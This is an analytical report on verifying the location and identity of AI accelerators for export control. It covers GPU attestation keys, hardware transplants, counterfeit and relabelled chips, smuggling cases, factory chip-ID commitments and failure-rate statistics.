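Auditors can inspect a distant data centre more cheaply by video. In a directed walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the data centre while an auditor gives instructions over a live link. The auditor might ask to see the outside of the building, then a particular rack, then the serial number of one server inside it. The employee may also have to hold up a code that the auditor has just made up. These unpredictable requests are meant to defeat recordings and AI-generated video, which Avellar and Grunewald regard as a significant threat. They also want the video to carry signed timestamps and location data, although they accept that this makes forgery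 harder but still possible.

None of this exposes a dummy server, because a replica with the right sticker can appear in a live, authentic video. An auditor watching from Washington would see less than the Commerce officer could see in the warehouse, and couldn't lift a machine or feel whether it was warm. The walkthrough becomes much more useful if the auditor has the employee switch on a chosen server and then receives the GPUs' signatures directly. Showing the signatures to the camera on a screen isn't enough, because the operator controls the screen.

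The International Atomic Energy Agency watches nuclear material with fixed cameras in tamper-indicating housings, and UN inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras to monitor missile-engine test stands. For data centres, Avellar and Grunewald propose cameras that prove their identity cryptographically. Each camera would be in view of another, which would record any interference with it. Laser scanners could also detect anything that crosses a boundary around the servers.

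Such a camera system can show that nobody has removed the machines since an inspector tested them, as can tamper-evident seals. It cannot show whether the machines were genuine to begin with, so if the cameras are installed around a room full of replicas, they will show only that the replicas have not moved.

### Cost and intrusion

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections and random returns high for effectiveness, and fixed cameras and video walkthroughs medium. They consider on-site inspections the most invasive of the four. Fixed cameras intrude mainly during installation, whereas walkthroughs and returns need the owner's help each time. The high rating for on-site inspections seems to depend on inspectors following the advice to probe the equipment. A visit limited to reading labels deserves a much lower rating.

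Once an inspector is in the building, a proper test gives more assurance for little extra effort. If unpacking a server, starting it and collecting its signatures takes half an hour, the 29 checks that would detect a 10% shortfall take about two working days. The 299 checks for a 1% shortfall take nearly four weeks, which is hard to justify except for a very large or very suspicious buyer. If pings were the routine check on running chips, inspectors could spend more of that time on equipment in storage.

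Avellar and Grunewald think that even the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027 would not fully close the agency's resource gap. They suggest that accredited private auditors could take on some of the work, though no accreditation system exists yet. The allegation about a "friendly" auditor suggests that such a system should not let the seller or the buyer pick the auditor, because that would give the inspected party control over the sample. BIS could instead assign and rotate the auditors itself.

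Storage needs a separate rule because servers can't answer pings while they sit in a warehouse, sometimes for long periods. BIS could give a buyer a fixed period to bring each server online and have it answer a ping. After that, the buyer would have to let an inspector choose boxes and switch on what is inside. An honest buyer would lose little, since expensive GPUs earn nothing in storage.

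## Where an accelerator's identity is stored, and what can be moved

An inspector who starts a server and collects its signatures learns which keys are in the building. Whether the signatures also show that the GPUs are there depends on where the keys are stored. The Johor server carries identifying numbers in the silicon of each GPU, in security chips on its circuit boards, in rewritable memory and on printed labels. With the right tools, someone can move most of these parts without moving the others.

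### When a transplant helps an evader

Suppose the cloud company wants one of its eight GPUs to work in Shenzhen while the registry continues to show it in Johor. The company has to keep whatever identifies the GPU to the registry in Johor and send whatever does the computing to Shenzhen. An identity transplant therefore helps only if the two can be separated.

A signing key inside the compute die keeps the accelerator's identity with the hardware that does the computing. When the die goes from Johor to Shenzhen, the key goes with it. A workshop there can give the die a new board and label, but its signature will still match the old registry entry. Nothing left in Johor can produce that signature. If the company keeps the die offline, a registry that tracks dies will show that the GPU has stopped responding.

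The same move defeats a registry that tracks boards. The company sends the die to Shenzhen and leaves its original board in Johor, with the genuine serial number and label. If the company solders a cheaper or faulty GPU in its place, the board also looks complete. Tracking by chassis is even weaker, because a technician can remove the GPU boards without soldering.

Tracking dies also makes ordinary repairs easier to handle. A registry of dies needs no correction when a technician moves a working GPU from a burnt-out board to a new one, whereas a registry of boards would still list the scrapped board.

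The argument depends on the key staying secret, because anyone who copied it could clone the identity. It also assumes that the key and the compute circuits are on the same die. If a package holds two compute dies, a key in one identifies the other only as long as nobody can separate them and keep both working. A key in the die also does not identify the memory that the die needs to be useful, so binding the memory to the die takes further measures.

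### A key in the compute die

When Nvidia makes an H100, for example, it burns a secret number called the Device Identity Key into the die's fuses, which are tiny switches that work only once. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes the key as unique and unchangeable. It says that only one small security processor on the die can read the key, so neither the server's owner nor the driver software can.

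Nvidia publishes few details of this system, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed much of it from patents, open-source driver code and the traffic between the driver and the GPU. Accounts differ on which processor handles attestation. In Nvidia's patents, it is one called SEC2. Gu and colleagues note that *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a talk by engineers from Nvidia and Microsoft (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), names the Foundation Security Processor instead. An Nvidia engineer wrote on the company's developer forum that the GPU System Processor signs the messages. The disagreement does not matter for a registry, because all three processors are on the same die and move with it.

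The fused key does not sign the final report directly. The H100 goes through a chain of steps:

1. When the GPU starts, permanent code on the die runs first. It loads the next piece of firmware only after checking that the firmware is authentic.
2. The GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of that firmware to derive a second pair of keys, the attestation key. A measurement here is a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code.
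3. The GPU uses the Device Identity Key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.
4. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. The attestation certificate and the device identity certificate come from the GPU. The other three (provisioner, model and root) come with Nvidia's driver. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, so that a corrupted driver cannot supply a false one.
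5. The verifier checks the signatures along the chain, and asks an online Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
6. The GPU produces a report and signs it with the attestation key. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of some piece of firmware or configuration.
7. The verifier checks the signature on the report and compares the hashes with reference values from Nvidia.

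For a location check, the GPU would also have to sign the landmark server's random number. The registry would need to record the public half of the Device Identity Key. The attestation key depends on the firmware, so if the registry recorded its public half instead, a routine update could make the same GPU look like a new one.

The revocation check in the fifth step could be useful for export control. If Nvidia revoked the certificate of a GPU it knew smugglers had taken, every verifier that consulted the service would find out. But revocation would not stop the GPU from working. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list an ordinary operating mode in which the confidential-computing protections are off, and a GPU in Shenzhen can run in that mode without ever signing a report.

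Nvidia built this chain for confidential computing, which lets a cloud customer check that a GPU is genuine before trusting it with private data. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the GPU generates the report while it boots in confidential mode, and the operator has to reset the GPU to change modes. The mode also needs a compatible AMD or Intel processor in the server. A registry that relied on this particular report would have to ask operators to accept these constraints.

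The A100, the H100's predecessor, offers only partial GPU attestation, according to a comparison in the same talk. A registry that covered A100s might therefore have to rely on other identifiers for them.

Gu and colleagues exclude sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe its internal connections, from the threats they consider. They think such attacks would be difficult and carry a high risk of destroying the silicon. They do consider an attacker who removes the whole GPU from a server, which is much closer to what a smuggler does.

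AMD has a comparable design for its server processors. According to the IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service*, each certificate covers the public key of one physical processor combined with a particular set of firmware. A verifier can fetch the certificates from AMD's online service. AMD's *Why Device Provenance Matters* explains that the company also offers signed production records of where the silicon came from, which a customer retrieves by scanning a product's barcode or typing in its serial number. The signature authenticates the record but doesn't prove that the customer has the part it describes, because a copied barcode would retrieve the same record.

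Neither design shows where AMD's Instinct accelerators or Google's TPUs keep their keys. A registry covering those products would first need AMD and Google to disclose this, particularly since AMD builds its largest accelerators from several dies in one package. All makers could use the same checking procedure. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, has one in which the server detects which devices are present, then collects and checks signed measurements from each.

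### Security chips on the board

Some Nvidia boards carry a second root of trust outside the GPU package, which Nvidia calls an external root of trust. Gu and colleagues identify the one used with the H100 as a controller made by Microchip. An Nvidia engineer described its role in a forum thread about the H100's root of trust. The external chip starts before the GPU and checks the firmware that the GPU's own security processor is about to load. Permanent code inside the GPU then checks the same firmware. The external chip also controls updates to the board's flash memory, and can sign statements about itself and the contents of that memory.

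The external security chip does not sign the GPU's report, so its signature identifies only the chip itself and, at most, the board around it. Someone could remove the GPU package and leave the security chip in Johor, or solder the security chip onto another board, and its signature would still be valid. The engineer also described the chip as part of the chain only "if present", so a registry that required its signature might reject genuine H100s built without the chip.

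All of Nvidia's external roots of trust hold certificates that lead back to an Nvidia root certificate, and the company supports no others. This chain shows only that Nvidia vouched for a part, so a verifier also has to check what kind of part it is.

A switch tray in one of Nvidia's GB200 racks holds the chips that link the rack's GPUs to one another, but no GPUs of its own. Nvidia's attestation documentation lists five external roots of trust on each tray: one for the management controller, one for the tray's processor, one for a programmable chip and two for the switch chips. The tray also has a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standardised security chip found in many ordinary computers. One tray can therefore sign with six different keys, none of which belongs to a GPU.

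Nvidia sets up the key in the TPM before the tray reaches the customer. The key's certificate chains through the manufacturing facility and an intermediate certificate to Nvidia's root. The TPM's manufacturer certifies another key, which can only decrypt and is used to prove possession of the TPM. The TPM signs measurements of the software that starts the tray's operating system. If a smuggler removed every GPU from the rack, the TPM could still sign accurate measurements of that software, and a registry that counted those signatures as evidence of GPUs would not detect their removal.

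According to the documentation, a caller requesting these signatures can supply a random number for the external roots of trust to sign along with the measurements. If a request made through the tray's operating system omits the number, the tray's management controller generates one. A landmark server should always send its own number, as it does in a ping.

### Rewritable memory

The H100's board has a small memory chip that keeps its contents when the power is off. It holds start-up firmware and, according to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the device certificate and the setting for confidential mode. The private key stays in the fuses on the die. The certificate is public, so copying it does no harm.

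Moving this memory chip does little to help an evader. If a workshop puts it on a board with another H100, the verifier's check fails because that GPU's private key doesn't match the public key in the certificate. If the workshop moves the GPU without the memory chip, the GPU arrives without its certificate, but the new owner could copy the certificate across or run the GPU in ordinary mode and never attest.

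Nvidia's ConnectX-8, a network adapter for AI servers, also keeps its certificates in several places. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a chain of six certificates. The first three are part of the device's software image. Nvidia adds the fourth during manufacture and keeps it in write-protected memory. The adapter generates the last two each time it starts and holds them in memory that is erased when the power goes off. The fifth contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the sixth contains a hash of the running firmware. The adapter signs its measurements with the private key that matches the sixth certificate. The newer ConnectX-9 stores its certificates the same way.

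Write protection makes the fourth certificate harder to alter, and a thief who copied all six would still need the private key to sign anything. The main weakness for tracking is that the adapter is a separate part, so a technician can install it in another server, or leave it in place and remove the GPUs. ConnectX-8 does, however, have spare slots where customers can install their own certificate chains. A registry operator could in principle use one to issue its own certificates instead of relying on Nvidia's, but the external roots of trust do not offer this option.

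Nvidia's GPU monitoring program, nvidia-smi, also reports several identifiers that involve no signature. According to its manual, the serial number belongs to the board and matches the number on the label, so two GPUs on one board may share it. Each GPU also has its own UUID, a longer identifier that appears on no label, and a unique 64-bit device number. On some systems, the program can also report the chassis serial number and the GPU's slot.

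Nvidia describes both the serial number and the UUID as immutable, but a transplant may separate them. The UUID identifies the GPU, so it should move with the GPU to a new board, while the serial number should stay with the old board. A registry that recorded both could therefore show that a known GPU had been moved to a different board. However, software on the operator's server reports these numbers, and an operator who controls that software can make it return whatever the registry expects. Unsigned identifiers therefore help track honest operators' repairs but are much less useful against smugglers.

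### The printed label

Anyone can read the serial number on an accelerator's label. On an H100 card, the label is on the rear plate near the mounting bracket and includes a barcode, according to Nvidia's guide to finding serial numbers (2023). The number is also available through the driver and, on many servers, through the management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff supervise the machine remotely. According to the guide, some servers have no such controller, and some controllers cannot list a GPU's serial number.

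The easiest transplant is to move only the label. Prosecutors say this was done with a hair dryer in the Supermicro case. An inspector can catch it by switching the machine on and comparing the label with the serial number that the software reports. This check won't catch a transplanted GPU, because the label and the board's serial number still match after a workshop removes the original GPU and solders another in its place.

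Inspectors could also easily misjudge an accelerator's computing power from its circuit board. The CMP 170HX is an Nvidia card for mining cryptocurrency, with deliberately restricted arithmetic. The review *All GB/s without FLOPS* took one apart and found its circuit board almost identical to that of one version of the A100. The review considers it unlikely that altered firmware could lift the card's restrictions, because Nvidia signs the firmware.

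### Workshops that move gaming GPUs

Chinese workshops already remove GPUs from their boards on a commercial scale, though the published cases involve gaming cards. The workshops lift off the package, which in a gaming card is the die on a small base with solder contacts underneath. News reports usually describe this as moving the die. The memory chips sit around the package on the board, and the workshops move them separately.

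Tom's Hardware reported that a Russian technician known as VIK-on demonstrated the process on an RTX 4090. The standard card has memory chips on only one side of its board. Chinese sellers offer a kit for about $142 with a cooler and a replacement board that takes memory on both sides. VIK-on moved the GPU and its twelve 2 GB memory chips to the new board and added twelve more, which doubled the card's memory to 48 GB.

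The twelve extra memory chips cost $24 each, and all the parts together cost $430. Someone who had bought the card at its launch price of $1,599 would have spent $2,029 in total. Finished 48 GB cards sold in China for around $3,320, which leaves about $1,290 for labour, equipment and profit, or less if the seller paid more than the launch price.

The card's firmware also checks at start-up whether a device ID matches the one in the chip. VIK-on got around this check by using a leaked, modified version of the firmware. A check that pairs a chip with its board is therefore only as secure as the firmware that performs it.

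The next-generation RTX 5090 is rebuilt in something closer to a factory. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China* describes a video from inside a Shenzhen company called CT, which had stacks of new retail cards from several brands. Under US export restrictions, only a "D" variant of the 5090 is supposed to be available in China. Workers test the cards, reject defective ones and strip the rest. Industrial soldering equipment then transfers the GPU and memory to new boards. The rebuilt cards are thin enough for eight to fit in one server, and each is tested for 24 hours before sale. The article gives no output figure, but the production line suggests that CT rebuilds cards in volume.

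CT and the kit sellers do this work because AI companies want more memory and denser servers. Nothing in either report suggests that they want to hide a GPU's identity. But each conversion would affect a registry of boards in the same way as deliberate hiding, because it separates a working GPU from its original board. Many gaming cards would be hard to register by board anyway. A user in the Nvidia forum thread *Nvidia gpu serial numbers* observed that GeForce cards, the gaming line that includes both models, always seem to report their serial number to software as "N/A".

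Demand for this kind of work has probably grown. The price of a server with A100s rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by mid-2026, and companies were adapting gaming GPUs for AI, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*.

### Data-centre packages with stacked memory

In accelerators such as the A100 and H100, the memory comes in stacks that sit beside the die on a thin connecting layer called an interposer, all within one package. A workshop that moved the package would take the memory with it, so it would have fewer parts to transfer than with a gaming card. But the package is large, and damage to the joints inside it can be permanent.

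The financial risk is also greater for an H100. If one transplant in 20 ruined the GPU, the average loss per transplant would be about $80 for an RTX 4090 at its launch price, but $1,250 for an H100 worth, say, $25,000.

China has a repair trade with many of the necessary skills. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, reported that about a dozen small companies were fixing Nvidia AI chips, mainly H100s and A100s. One repaired up to 500 a month, charged $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU, and had a test room with space for 256 servers. Another repaired up to 200 a month and charged about 10% of the original price. Their services included diagnosing and repairing faults in circuit boards and GPU memory, and replacing broken parts.

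None of that necessarily involves moving a package to another board. Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* says the shops can "probably" resolder GPU packages, but that a cracked die, or an interposer whose layers have separated, is beyond repair. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* reports that companies were stripping used A100s and H100s and rebuilding them into custom systems. That could equally mean using new boards or putting complete cards into different servers.

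Two other reports are weak evidence of more extensive hardware modification. In one, Chinese sellers offered A100s with 96 GB of memory, which Nvidia never sold as a standard model, for $18,000 to $19,800. Tom's Hardware's *Enhanced Nvidia A100 GPUs appear in China's second-hand market* could not establish whether the cards were engineering samples or custom models Nvidia had made for a client, so the listings don't show that a workshop added memory.

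The other report is about removing stacked memory from a package. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in the SemiWiki forum thread *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?*, believes that a chip-design company sent such memory to China in packages with very weak solder so that buyers could easily take it out. If SemiAnalysis is right, Chinese companies want the memory enough to salvage it, but these packages were designed to be taken apart, so they are weak evidence of whether a workshop could dismantle an H100 and reuse the pieces.

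Moving a complete H100 package to another board therefore seems feasible but undocumented, and the designers of a registry should probably assume it can happen. If the job cost about as much as a difficult repair, a smuggler could defeat a registry of boards for around $2,800 per GPU plus the price of a spare board. That is a modest addition to the cost of a $25,000 GPU, especially at the prices banned chips fetch in China. Dismantling the package looks much harder, and the key would still move with the computing circuits because both are in the die.

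### What a registry would see

The table assumes that the smuggler wants the GPU's computing in China and the registry entry to look correct in Johor.

| Where the identity is stored | What moves | What the registry then sees | Remaining defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuses on the compute die | The GPU, to a new board in China | A silent GPU, or a valid reply that arrives too late for Johor | Regular pings, and an inspection when a GPU goes silent |
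| External root of trust on the GPU's board | The GPU leaves, and the security chip stays | A valid signature from the security chip | Accept only the GPU's own signature |
| TPM in a switch tray | The GPUs leave, and the switch tray stays | Valid signatures about the tray's software | Require a signature from every registered GPU |
| Keys and certificates in a ConnectX-8 adapter | The GPUs leave, and the adapter stays | A valid signature from the adapter | Require a signature from every registered GPU |
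| Device certificate in the board's memory | The memory chip, or a copy of its contents, to a board with another GPU | The right certificate with a signature that does not match | Never accept a certificate without a fresh signature |
| Board serial number | The GPU leaves, and another takes its place on the board | The right serial number | File each GPU's public key alongside the board number |
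| Chassis serial number | The GPU boards, unplugged from the server | The right chassis | Register and challenge all eight GPUs separately |
| Printed label | The sticker, to a dummy or another card | The right number, if an inspector only reads labels | Switch the machine on and obtain the GPU's signature |

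## Relabelled, counterfeit and reflashed chips in a registry

Location and identity checks rely on the registry entry, which may be false from the start. A registry can list a lesser chip as a controlled one, or omit a controlled chip shipped as something else. It can also attach one identity to two devices, list a device that does not exist, or list a working chip as defunct. Repair shops and prosecutors have described examples of some of these. The others are possibilities inferred from how a registry works.

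### Lesser chips sold as better ones

The best-documented fakes are gaming cards. The repair shop NorthWest Repair opened a supposed RTX 4090 and found the chip from an RTX 3080 Ti, a generation older, according to Tom's Hardware's *Scam Nvidia RTX 4090 uses a relabeled RTX 3080 Ti GPU*, which 3DTested also published. The older chip, the GA102, has the same pattern of contacts as the AD102 in a real RTX 4090, so both fit the same boards. The forgers had polished off the old marking and printed a new one, leaving the position of a resistor on the chip's base as the only visible difference.

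The card was not meant to work. TechSpot reports that some of the card's memory chips held 256 MB instead of 2 GB, and that the electrical resistance was so high that it was "almost as if the core wasn't even there".

Other repairers have found similar cards. Tom's Hardware's *GPU scam resells RTX 3090 as a 4090* reports that a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili took apart a pristine-looking card and found a GA102 with a false AD102 marking. TechSpot's *Repair technician finds three of four RTX 4090s were fakes* describes a customer who sent in four broken cards, only one of which was genuine. It also mentions a card bought on Amazon that contained the chip from an RTX 4080.

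The victims in these cases were buyers, and none of the reports suggests that anyone tried to deceive an export authority. But the United States barred exports of the RTX 4090 to China in October 2023, so a smuggler could send a genuine card there and register a fake in its place. A working RTX 4080 chip in an RTX 4090's housing would be a better substitute than a dead fake, because it starts normally and differs from the genuine card only in computing power.

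### Controlled chips shipped as something else

A smuggler can also disguise a controlled chip by changing its label and shipping description. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) describes one alleged scheme. Conspirators bought Nvidia GPUs through front buyers, claiming that the customers were in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. At several US warehouses, workers for Fanyue "Tom" Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with ones bearing the name of a nonexistent company, SANDKYAN. The shipping papers listed the goods as generic computer parts.

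A second defendant, Benlin Yuan, allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the mislabelled GPUs for a Hong Kong logistics company and agreed to tell them not to say that the goods were going to China. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China.

A third man, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty with his company in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. According to court documents, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using paperwork that misdescribed the goods and the recipients. At an assumed $25,000 each, that is about 6,400 GPUs. His plea does not settle the allegation about the SANDKYAN labels, which EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) still reported as an allegation in December 2026.

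This trick keeps chips out of a registry that starts at the border, because nobody registers a box labelled as generic computer parts. The March wording of the Chip Security Act covers chips sent to or moved within a foreign country, so a sale to a supposed American customer might not create an entry either. If the manufacturer had registered every GPU before selling it, the registry would have listed the GPUs in the SANDKYAN shipment as sold to American buyers, who could not show they still had them. The new label would not have helped the smuggler, because it changes nothing inside the GPU.

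### Duplicate and empty entries

Swapping serial numbers could leave two chips with the same identity, though Avellar and Grunewald give no example involving AI chips. A registry can detect a duplicate if both devices appear in its records, for instance because operators in Johor and Jakarta report the same number. It is much less likely to detect one if the second device is running offline in Shenzhen.

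The Supermicro case is the closest example of registry entries with no working device behind them. In August 2025 the company's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises, according to EconoTimes, but prosecutors allege that the machines on show were dummies. If each server should have held eight GPUs, a registry that relied on that count would have contained 16,856 entries for GPUs that were not there.

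A registry can reduce this risk by not creating entries from a count or a list of serial numbers. It could instead require each GPU to sign a fresh random number at registration, and take the matching public key and model name from the manufacturer rather than the buyer.

### What reflashing can and cannot change

Reflashing means replacing the firmware, the code in the board's rewritable memory that starts the GPU and sets many of its limits. New firmware might change the model name or memory size that a card reports, alter its power limit, or slow it down. Reflashing does not change the silicon, so it cannot add computing cores that the die lacks.

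Firmware can hide computing power more convincingly than it can fake it. A speed test will expose a weak GPU that reports itself as an H100, but not an H100 whose firmware limits its speed. The operator could restore the original firmware after the inspector left.

Nvidia's RTX 4090D, a weaker version of the RTX 4090 for the Chinese market, shows how a manufacturer can limit reflashing. btarunr reports in *NVIDIA's China-only GeForce RTX 4090D Launched with Fewer Shaders* that the card's firmware and driver limit its performance. The card also has a different device ID, the number that identifies its model to software, which blocks firmware copied from an RTX 4090. Nvidia also enabled fewer of the cores in the silicon. The AD102 die has 144 groups of cores, of which the RTX 4090 uses 128 and the RTX 4090D uses 114.

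The RTX 4090 is banned and the RTX 4090D is permitted because of those 14 groups. A reader commenting below the article calculated that the RTX 4090 scores about 5,283 on the export rules' performance measure and the RTX 4090D about 4,700. The limit is 4,800, so switching on three more groups would take the RTX 4090D over it.

The device ID is probably a weaker protection than the disabled cores, because it depends on firmware that won't run on the wrong chip. A technician who doubled an RTX 4090's memory got past a similar check with leaked, modified firmware. If Nvidia disables the cores by burning fuses in the die, no firmware can re-enable them.

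None of this is a documented case of someone reflashing a data-centre accelerator to deceive a registry. The dead RTX 4090 fakes did not need reflashing, because a card that never starts reports no model name. Still, the evidence is a good reason not to fill in a registry entry from the model name shown by the operator's software.

### Reading the ID in the die

An inspector who distrusts the firmware can try to read an identifier directly from the silicon. The electronic chip ID (ECID) typically records the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on that wafer, according to nacicankaya in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*. The factory burns the ID into one-time fuses while testing the wafer, before packaging.

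1. The inspector finds the chip's test port, a set of four or five contacts on the circuit board.
2. The inspector connects a standard adapter and reads the ECID from the die. The package stays closed.
3. The inspector looks up the lot, wafer and position in the factory's production record, which should show what kind of die was made there.
4. The inspector compares that answer with the model and owner in the registry.

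This would expose the relabelled RTX 3080 Ti chip, if enough of it still worked to be read. The chip is a GA102, made by Samsung, but it was marked as an AD102, which is made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips. Changing the marking on the package would not add the older die to TSMC's records.

The factory record would be less useful for telling an RTX 4090 from an RTX 4090D, because both contain an AD102 die. The inspector would also need Nvidia's record of which product each die went into.

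Rewriting an ECID is hard because a fuse can be blown but not restored. If an unblown fuse stands for 0 and a blown fuse for 1, someone who could still reach the programming circuit might change 1010 to 1011 or 1110, but never to 0110, which would require restoring the first fuse. As nacicankaya puts it, an attacker could corrupt the ID but not set it to an arbitrary value.

Blowing a few more fuses might still be enough to imitate a neighbouring die, since the IDs of two dies on one wafer differ only in their coordinates. The manufacturer can prevent this by locking the fuses after programming, or by adding check digits that would almost always stop matching if someone blew more fuses.

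An attacker would have to open the package and rebuild the circuit with a focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits material on a microscopic scale, to choose the new value freely. Laboratories can look for signs that someone has reassembled a package. Sensitive surface tests should in principle also find traces of the acids, although nacicankaya found no published demonstration of this.

The larger weakness is that an ECID is only a number, so a small circuit behind the test contacts of a dummy could return a copied one. Manufacturers can also lock test ports on finished products. nacicankaya describes what the industry standard provides for and does not report reading an ECID from an H100. The ECID is most useful alongside a signature from the GPU, or when a GPU is too badly damaged to sign.

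### A public commitment to the production record

The comparison in step 3 works only if the factory's record is accurate. A TSMC insider helping smugglers might delete or alter the entries for diverted chips. To guard against this, nacicankaya proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic commitment to its list of chip IDs, a short number that fixes the list's contents without revealing them.

The method uses a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. For four chips it works like this:

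- TSMC hashes each chip's ID to get *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄.
- It hashes the first pair together to get *h*₁₂, and the second pair to get *h*₃₄.
- It hashes *h*₁₂ and *h*₃₄ together to get the root, and publishes only that.

Suppose an inspector finds the third chip in a warehouse and reads its ECID. TSMC supplies two numbers, *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The inspector hashes the ECID to get *h*₃, combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, and combines *h*₁₂ with *h*₃₄ to get the root. If the result matches the published root, the chip's ID was on the list when TSMC published it. If TSMC had changed one digit of the ID since then, the roots would not match.

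Each doubling of the list adds one number to the proof, so the proof for a list of a million chips has about 20 numbers. Certificate Transparency, the public log of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, is built on the same kind of structure and has recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013.

A practical version would also have to prevent people from guessing IDs. A production lot usually has 25 wafers, each holding about 60 dies as large as the H100's, so someone who knew the lot could find the fourth chip's ID by hashing up to about 1,500 possible IDs and comparing the results with *h*₄. TSMC could prevent this by adding a secret random number to each ID before hashing it, and giving the inspector only the random number for the chip in question.

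The commitment would prove that nobody has altered the list since publication, but not that the list was complete or true when published. TSMC could have left out a batch of chips or included IDs for chips it never made. nacicankaya thinks this worry is contrived for past production, because somebody would have had to hide chips before governments had much reason to want hidden ones. That is a fair argument for committing early, but it is weaker for chips made after the system is in place.

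The root also cannot show by itself that an ID is absent. If TSMC told an inspector that it had no record of a chip, the inspector would need to see the full list to verify this, or a sorted tree in which the missing ID would fall between two adjacent entries. The commitment also does not record where a chip went after it left the factory.

Much of what nacicankaya writes about TSMC is inference. nacicankaya argues that TSMC "in all likelihood" has both a complete record and a unique ID on every chip, because the ECID standard is more than ten years old and a factory needs such IDs to trace defects. nacicankaya later writes that TSMC "most definitely" still has the archive, but cites no statement from the company. The inference seems reasonable, because it would be strange for a chipmaker to lose track of its own wafers.

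The danger of tampering is also inferred. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, who had allegedly stolen manufacturing secrets by photographing more than 1,000 confidential images on TSMC screens. Copying secrets differs from altering production records, but the case suggests that insiders can get at sensitive systems. Publishing a root requires almost no resources, so the proposal does not need strong evidence of the threat.

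### Balancing chips made against chips accounted for

With a trustworthy production record, a government could estimate how many chips have disappeared without first finding a smuggler. Every chip must fall into one of three groups:

chips made = chips registered + chips proven destroyed + chips missing.

Suppose a company has made 100,000 accelerators of one model. If the registry lists 96,000 and there is proof that 500 others have been destroyed, 3,500 are missing. These include all the chips that smugglers shipped under false names before anyone registered them. A SANDKYAN-style shipment would therefore be counted in the missing total even if nobody opened the boxes.

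Some of the missing chips would not have been smuggled. They might be in a distributor's stock or belong to honest owners who never filed the paperwork. Avellar and Grunewald would like a central registry to include chips re-exported from third countries, but doubt that every foreign government and re-exporter would cooperate. Chips that legally passed through an uncooperative country would also count as missing.

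"Chips made" needs a careful definition too. If the factory gives a die its ID during wafer testing, the list of IDs may include dies that later failed and never became products. The company would have to document those scrapped dies, or thousands of them would appear to be missing. Inspectors should check the scrap records, because someone could record good dies as scrap and sell them.

False entries distort the equation most. If a smuggler registers a fake in place of a real GPU, the count of registered chips is one too high and the count of missing chips is one too low. Inspectors can correct for this by sampling. If they test 300 random entries and find three fakes, that suggests about 1% of the 96,000 entries, or 960, are false, and about 4,460 chips are missing instead of 3,500. Because the sample is small, the true number of false entries could plausibly be anywhere from 200 to 2,800.

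A total also does not show which chips are missing. A government would have to compare the two lists ID by ID to identify them, and find out who last held each one. nacicankaya points to a 2019 proposal by Zhang and Guin in which every company in the supply chain signs the ECID when it passes the chip on. The last valid signature would give investigators a place to start.

### When reported failures become suspicious

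An operator can sell a registered GPU and explain its absence by reporting that it failed. This concern is based on the opportunity to do so rather than a documented case. One way to detect such false reports is to compare the operator's reported failure rate with the normal rate.

The 0.45% annual replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite is based on only six replacements in about 1,342 GPU-years of service. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, analysed records from Delta, a computing system at the University of Illinois. Its operators replaced four A100s that would not start and two H100s with memory faults. The ranges below assume that failures are independent and occur at a steady rate.

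| GPUs | Number | Days observed | Replaced | Annual rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 448 | 895 | 4 | 0.36% | 0.10–0.93% |
| H100 | 608 | 146 | 2 | 0.82% | 0.10–2.97% |
| Both | 1,056 | – | 6 | 0.45% | 0.16–0.97% |

If the annual replacement rate were exactly 0.45%, an operator with 10,000 GPUs would replace about 45 a year, and would replace 60 or more by chance in only about one year in 50. But the combined data are also compatible with 97 replacements a year, and the H100 data alone are compatible with almost 300. An official who treated 60 reports in a year as evidence of smuggling might well be accusing an honest company.

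Delta may also be a poor guide to commercial data centres. Its A100s were busy 51% of the time on average and its H100s 41%, and GPUs that train AI models around the clock may wear out faster. The H100s had been in service for less than five months, so the data could reflect early defects more than long-term wear. They were also part of combined processor modules rather than the H100 boards used in an ordinary eight-GPU server.

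Whether two failures in a single server justify an inspection depends on the true failure rate. At 0.45% a year, the chance that two or more of the eight GPUs in Johor would fail within a year is about 1 in 1,600, so two reported failures would justify an inspection. At 2.97%, the chance is about 1 in 40, so across thousands of similar servers, many honest operators would report two failures.

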